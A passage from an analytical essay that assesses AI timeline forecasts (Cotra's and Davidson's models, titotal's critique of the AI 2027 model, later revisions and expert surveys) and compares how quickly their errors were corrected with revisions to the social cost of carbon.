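Alexander adds that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in the measured growth, but that growth accounts for only about half of the move. The new growth rates moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came when Crox cut the compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, judging that AI systems in 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent figure was hard to support with data.

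### The study behind the estimate

Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, and counted the operations each needed. The newest needed about 1/44 as many as AlexNet, so the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months.

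Cotra lengthened this to two or three years. She reasoned that researchers improve unusually fast on a narrow task with a clear score, and that a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

A halving every 16 months means a gain of about 68 percent a year, far below the 200 percent that Epoch AI measured. In orders of magnitude, relying on the study caused about two-thirds of Cotra's error, and her own adjustment caused the other third. Alexander explains that later research found rates differing by a factor of ten between tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest gains, while the most advanced systems still had much room to improve.

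The newer rate is better supported but still uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, quotes three estimates for language models. Epoch AI estimates that the required compute halves every eight months, Gundlach and co-authors found about a threefold gain a year, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold. Epoch AI describes software as the least understood driver of AI progress, and its method can't fully separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data.

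No one has checked the corrected date against the event it predicts. Alexander's evidence for 2030 is that it matches what people in the field now expect. The measurements show that Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but they can't confirm her compute requirement.

### What the early critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the comparisons with brains and evolution, and expected some new method to make them irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would look hard for better ones and probably find them before then. He concluded that the date should be earlier than Cotra's whether or not existing methods were enough.

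Alexander replies that no such break had happened by 2026. Progress has mostly followed trends that forecasters could measure, including the one Cotra chose. The closest thing came around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, but he thinks this change was too small to explain her error. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been right that the date was too late, although the new method he expected has not appeared. His argument also gave no way to work out how much earlier the date should be.

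The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's report added little to one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's Law. Alexander finds this unconvincing, because a model can usefully work out what follows from an assumption. Nostalgebraist's better criticism turned out to be a passing remark that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time "on the wrong things".

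Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, had about two more years of data than Cotra and correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that she had used single growth rates, instead of ranges, for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computing. Cotra had let readers change these numbers, but her own forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to a date as early as the one typically forecast today. Modelers who ran DICE with best guesses for its inputs had the same problem.

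### An audit of the AI 2027 model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, is the most detailed outside examination of any of these models. After reading the code, titotal focused on the method that extends METR's time-horizon trend to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does the work of a company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply.

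The modelers gave 40 to 45 percent of the probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings takes

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, regardless of where it starts or how hard the tasks a superhuman coder must do are. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035, presumably because other runs used ordinary exponential growth, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The forecast's early dates therefore depended largely on the shape of the curve and little on what AI could do in 2025.

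titotal found several other faults:

- Run backward, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. One of the modelers had estimated a gain of 3 to 30 percent from AI tools.
- The write-up fitted a curve to scores on a METR benchmark, but the simulation ignored the fit and used dates that the forecasters had chosen.
- A graph that members of the team shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model. Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, confirmed that it was meant only to give a rough idea.

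METR's data had just 11 points. Two of titotal's curves fit them almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across a wider set of six curves, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

The AI Futures Project had offered money for corrections, and it paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team acknowledged a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on research, a flawed argument for the accelerating curve and too little attention to how well the model fit the past. Fixing the bug moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections together, including a few of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance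 of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent.

The team rejected the main objection and now thinks it should have given the accelerating curve more weight. It argues that an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, and an exponential curve never reaches an infinite horizon. It also argues that a 2,000-year project needs few skills beyond those needed for a 1,000-year project, so later doublings of task length should be easier. titotal replied that on the model's curve, AI would go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, too little time to add much computing power or data.

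The team's argument makes some eventual acceleration plausible, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or why each doubling should take 10 percent less time. Those assumptions produce the early dates.

The two sides disagreed less about how to use such forecasts. titotal warned people not to base life decisions on weak models and advised plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed about robust plans but pointed out that some decisions, such as whether to spend years at law school, require an assumption about AI, and that ignoring AI amounts to assuming it is far off. This is a good defense of making rough forecasts, but it doesn't justify circulating a graph that the model didn't produce.

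Many readers probably also misunderstood what the model was for. A note added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the most likely year and that the team's medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has said that his median originally set the date in the story and that the timelines model served mostly as a check. One team member estimated that the work on the model was about 5 percent of the work on the scenario. Many people reviewed drafts of the story, but almost none looked at the model's write-up, and nobody raised titotal's objections before publication.

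### An argument about climate modeling

In an online discussion with Lifland, another critic compared the accelerating curve to a hypothetical climate model in which the effect of carbon suddenly becomes anywhere from twice to infinitely larger in 2028, because the researchers think something similar might be happening on Jupiter. The critic objected that the modelers had based their argument on how people learn, although AI systems may learn quite differently.

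Lifland replied that climate change is easier to model from data than the arrival of advanced AI. He believed that even climate experts disagree about parameters for reasons that data can't settle, though he said he was far from an expert. He also said that intelligence agencies and professional forecasters often use intuitive estimates, and he asked whether the critic would raise the same objection to Cotra's report.

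The history of the SCC supports Lifland on this point. If guessed parameters disqualified a model, they would disqualify DICE too.

But the critic also wanted the modelers to state prominently which assumptions determined the result and to publish tests of what happened without them. The climate case supports this request. In 2010 the IWG printed separate results for each model, scenario and discount rate, so readers could see that a lower rate produced a much higher social cost of carbon. Readers of *AI 2027* had to look in a supplement to learn how much the forecast depended on the curve. Lifland accepted that the team should have made this clearer.

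The critic also accused the team of counting evidence twice. METR's trend had steepened in 2024, which the modelers cited as support for the accelerating curve. But their model separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research, and that could explain the steepening without an accelerating curve. Lifland answered that the two effects are distinct and could both be real. He is right, but the same few data points can't fully support both.

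### How the scenario has fared so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened since. In February, they found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July, after more data had come in.

The average combines very different results. Critics pointed out that, by the graders' own estimate in February, AI was giving research only 17 percent of the predicted boost, and that benchmark scores and data-center construction had raised the average. Revenue has since gone well past the prediction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion at an annual rate by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

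Three-quarters of the predicted pace is a good result for a scenario that many people dismissed as fantasy. It is weaker evidence for the timelines model, because the team based much of the scenario on judgment and other sources. A scenario can also turn out fairly accurate despite a flawed calculation, just as errors in DICE-2016's climate equations partly offset each other.

### Forecasts in late 2026

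The team's dates have since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate, which can change the forecast date enormously. These objections are close to those titotal made 14 months earlier. The team now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extend that trend.

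Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

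The most important evidence for Lifland and colleagues was METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of this happening by November.

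The team then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The runs of the team's model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use figures from METR or Anthropic. At the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times. Selecting the runs that match also relies on a part of the model that its makers considered very unlikely three months earlier. The team admits that it published quickly and may have made mistakes, and it hasn't determined why its model was wrong.

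Even so, the November forecast has a better basis than the one in *AI 2027*. METR estimated how fast a leading company's research is moving, which is much more relevant to the question than an estimate of the brain's compute or a curve fitted to 11 data points.

Other people, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, changed their minds at about the same time. Earlier in 2026 Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade or more away. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would probably equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid success in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

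Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast two weeks later, remained more skeptical. Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Forecasters who have seen much the same evidence still differ by a decade or more.

Some of the disagreement is about what happens after AI takes over research. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion leave out a limit on parallel work. Millions of AI researchers would still have to divide a problem, coordinate and combine their results. If that is difficult, automating research could speed it up much less than you would expect from the number of researchers.

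Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how well the date of a capability predicts its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November, they expect AI's effects to spread only as fast as people and organizations change, though they accept that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks.

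That gap weakens Patel's inference from mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line but can't check decisions about running a company or choosing a research program that way. But AI research may need less institutional change than medicine or law, because the companies building AI can use it immediately. Kapoor and co-authors could therefore be right about most of the economy while the AI Futures Project is right about AI laboratories.

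### What surveyed researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers offer a comparison that doesn't depend on compute-based models, although some respondents may have read them. AI Impacts, a research group, asks about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that AI can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do the same for every occupation.

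In the 2023 survey, the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that they could do every job by 2116. The first would seem to imply the second, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording strongly affects the answer. Processing the answers also requires judgment. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a probability curve to each person's few answers and then choose how to combine the curves.

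The survey date of 2047 lies between Davidson's median of 2043 and Cotra's of 2052. The surveys and the models roughly agreed in 2023, but this did little to guard against error. The same survey had given 2060 in 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey from 2019, had found almost no change in forecasts since 2016. Researchers who answered both times moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, shortly before the advances that made Cotra's forecast look slow.

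Forecasts of nearer events are easier to score, and researchers did badly on at least one. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, which would be about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

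Todd also scored forecasts from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd, more optimistic than most, expected 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
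| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most expected 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. Todd was scoring his own forecasts along with other people's, and he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. His account is still believable because he includes his failures, such as giving only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a major mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

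Most of these forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had little. This fits the argument that institutions slow AI's effects, but it could also mean that the largest effects haven't begun.

Experts in the 2023 survey therefore gave much later dates than the AI Futures Project gives now. But researchers have underestimated recent progress so often that their later dates are weak evidence against the project's. Their record doesn't show that 2027 is right either, because people who underestimated progress on benchmarks could still be right that replacing a research staff is much harder than doing well on them.

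### How quickly the forecasts changed

The AI modelers and their critics corrected mistakes faster than US officials corrected the SCC:

| Fault | Published | Criticism or new evidence | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's algorithms improve too slowly | 2020 | About 2022, by Hobbhahn | Cotra moved her own date to 2040 in 2022; Alexander reassessed the model in 2026 |
| Davidson's effective compute grows too slowly | 2023 | 2025, by Crox | Crox reran the model in 2025 |
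| The *AI 2027* timelines model contains a bug and a questionable curve | April 2025 | June 2025, by titotal | Bug fixed within months; a new model in December 2025 |
| The AI Futures Model underestimates AI's effect on research | August 2026 | Autumn 2026, by METR | New forecast in November 2026 |

The longest of these delays is about six years, and most are much shorter. The federal government took 13 years to replace the damage functions and lower its central discount rate.

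Part of the difference is that AI forecasters can compare their predictions of benchmark scores, spending and revenue with real figures within a year or two. Nobody can observe the damage from 4°C of warming, so a climate economist can be wrong about it for a whole career without any event revealing the error. AI forecasters also don't need a dozen government offices to agree on their numbers, and they won't have to defend last year's number in court.

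Frequent revision has its own drawbacks. Within about 18 months, the AI Futures Project published a story set in 2027, moved one modeler's median to late 2029, and then returned to 2027 for a somewhat different milestone. An agency that had based a rule on any of those dates would have had to rewrite it almost immediately. Updating in both directions is a sign of honesty, but such large changes also show that readers should not have relied much on any of the dates when making plans.

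A published correction can also go unnoticed. One reader of Crox's review was puzzled that it had received about a tenth as many votes as a recent fictional scenario on the same forum. Someone who wrote about the subject hadn't seen the review until Lifland passed it on.

The people who check these forecasts often work closely with those who make them. Alexander, who judged Cotra's report in 2026, is a co-author of *AI 2027*. Davidson discussed Crox's review with Crox before publication, and the review's data came from Epoch AI, which had programmed Davidson's model. Lifland read titotal's draft for errors. Such contact prevents misunderstandings, and it didn't stop titotal from publishing a severe critique. But the reviewers the team had invited missed the bug, and the critic who later found it was a physicist working in spare time, with no claim to expertise in AI.
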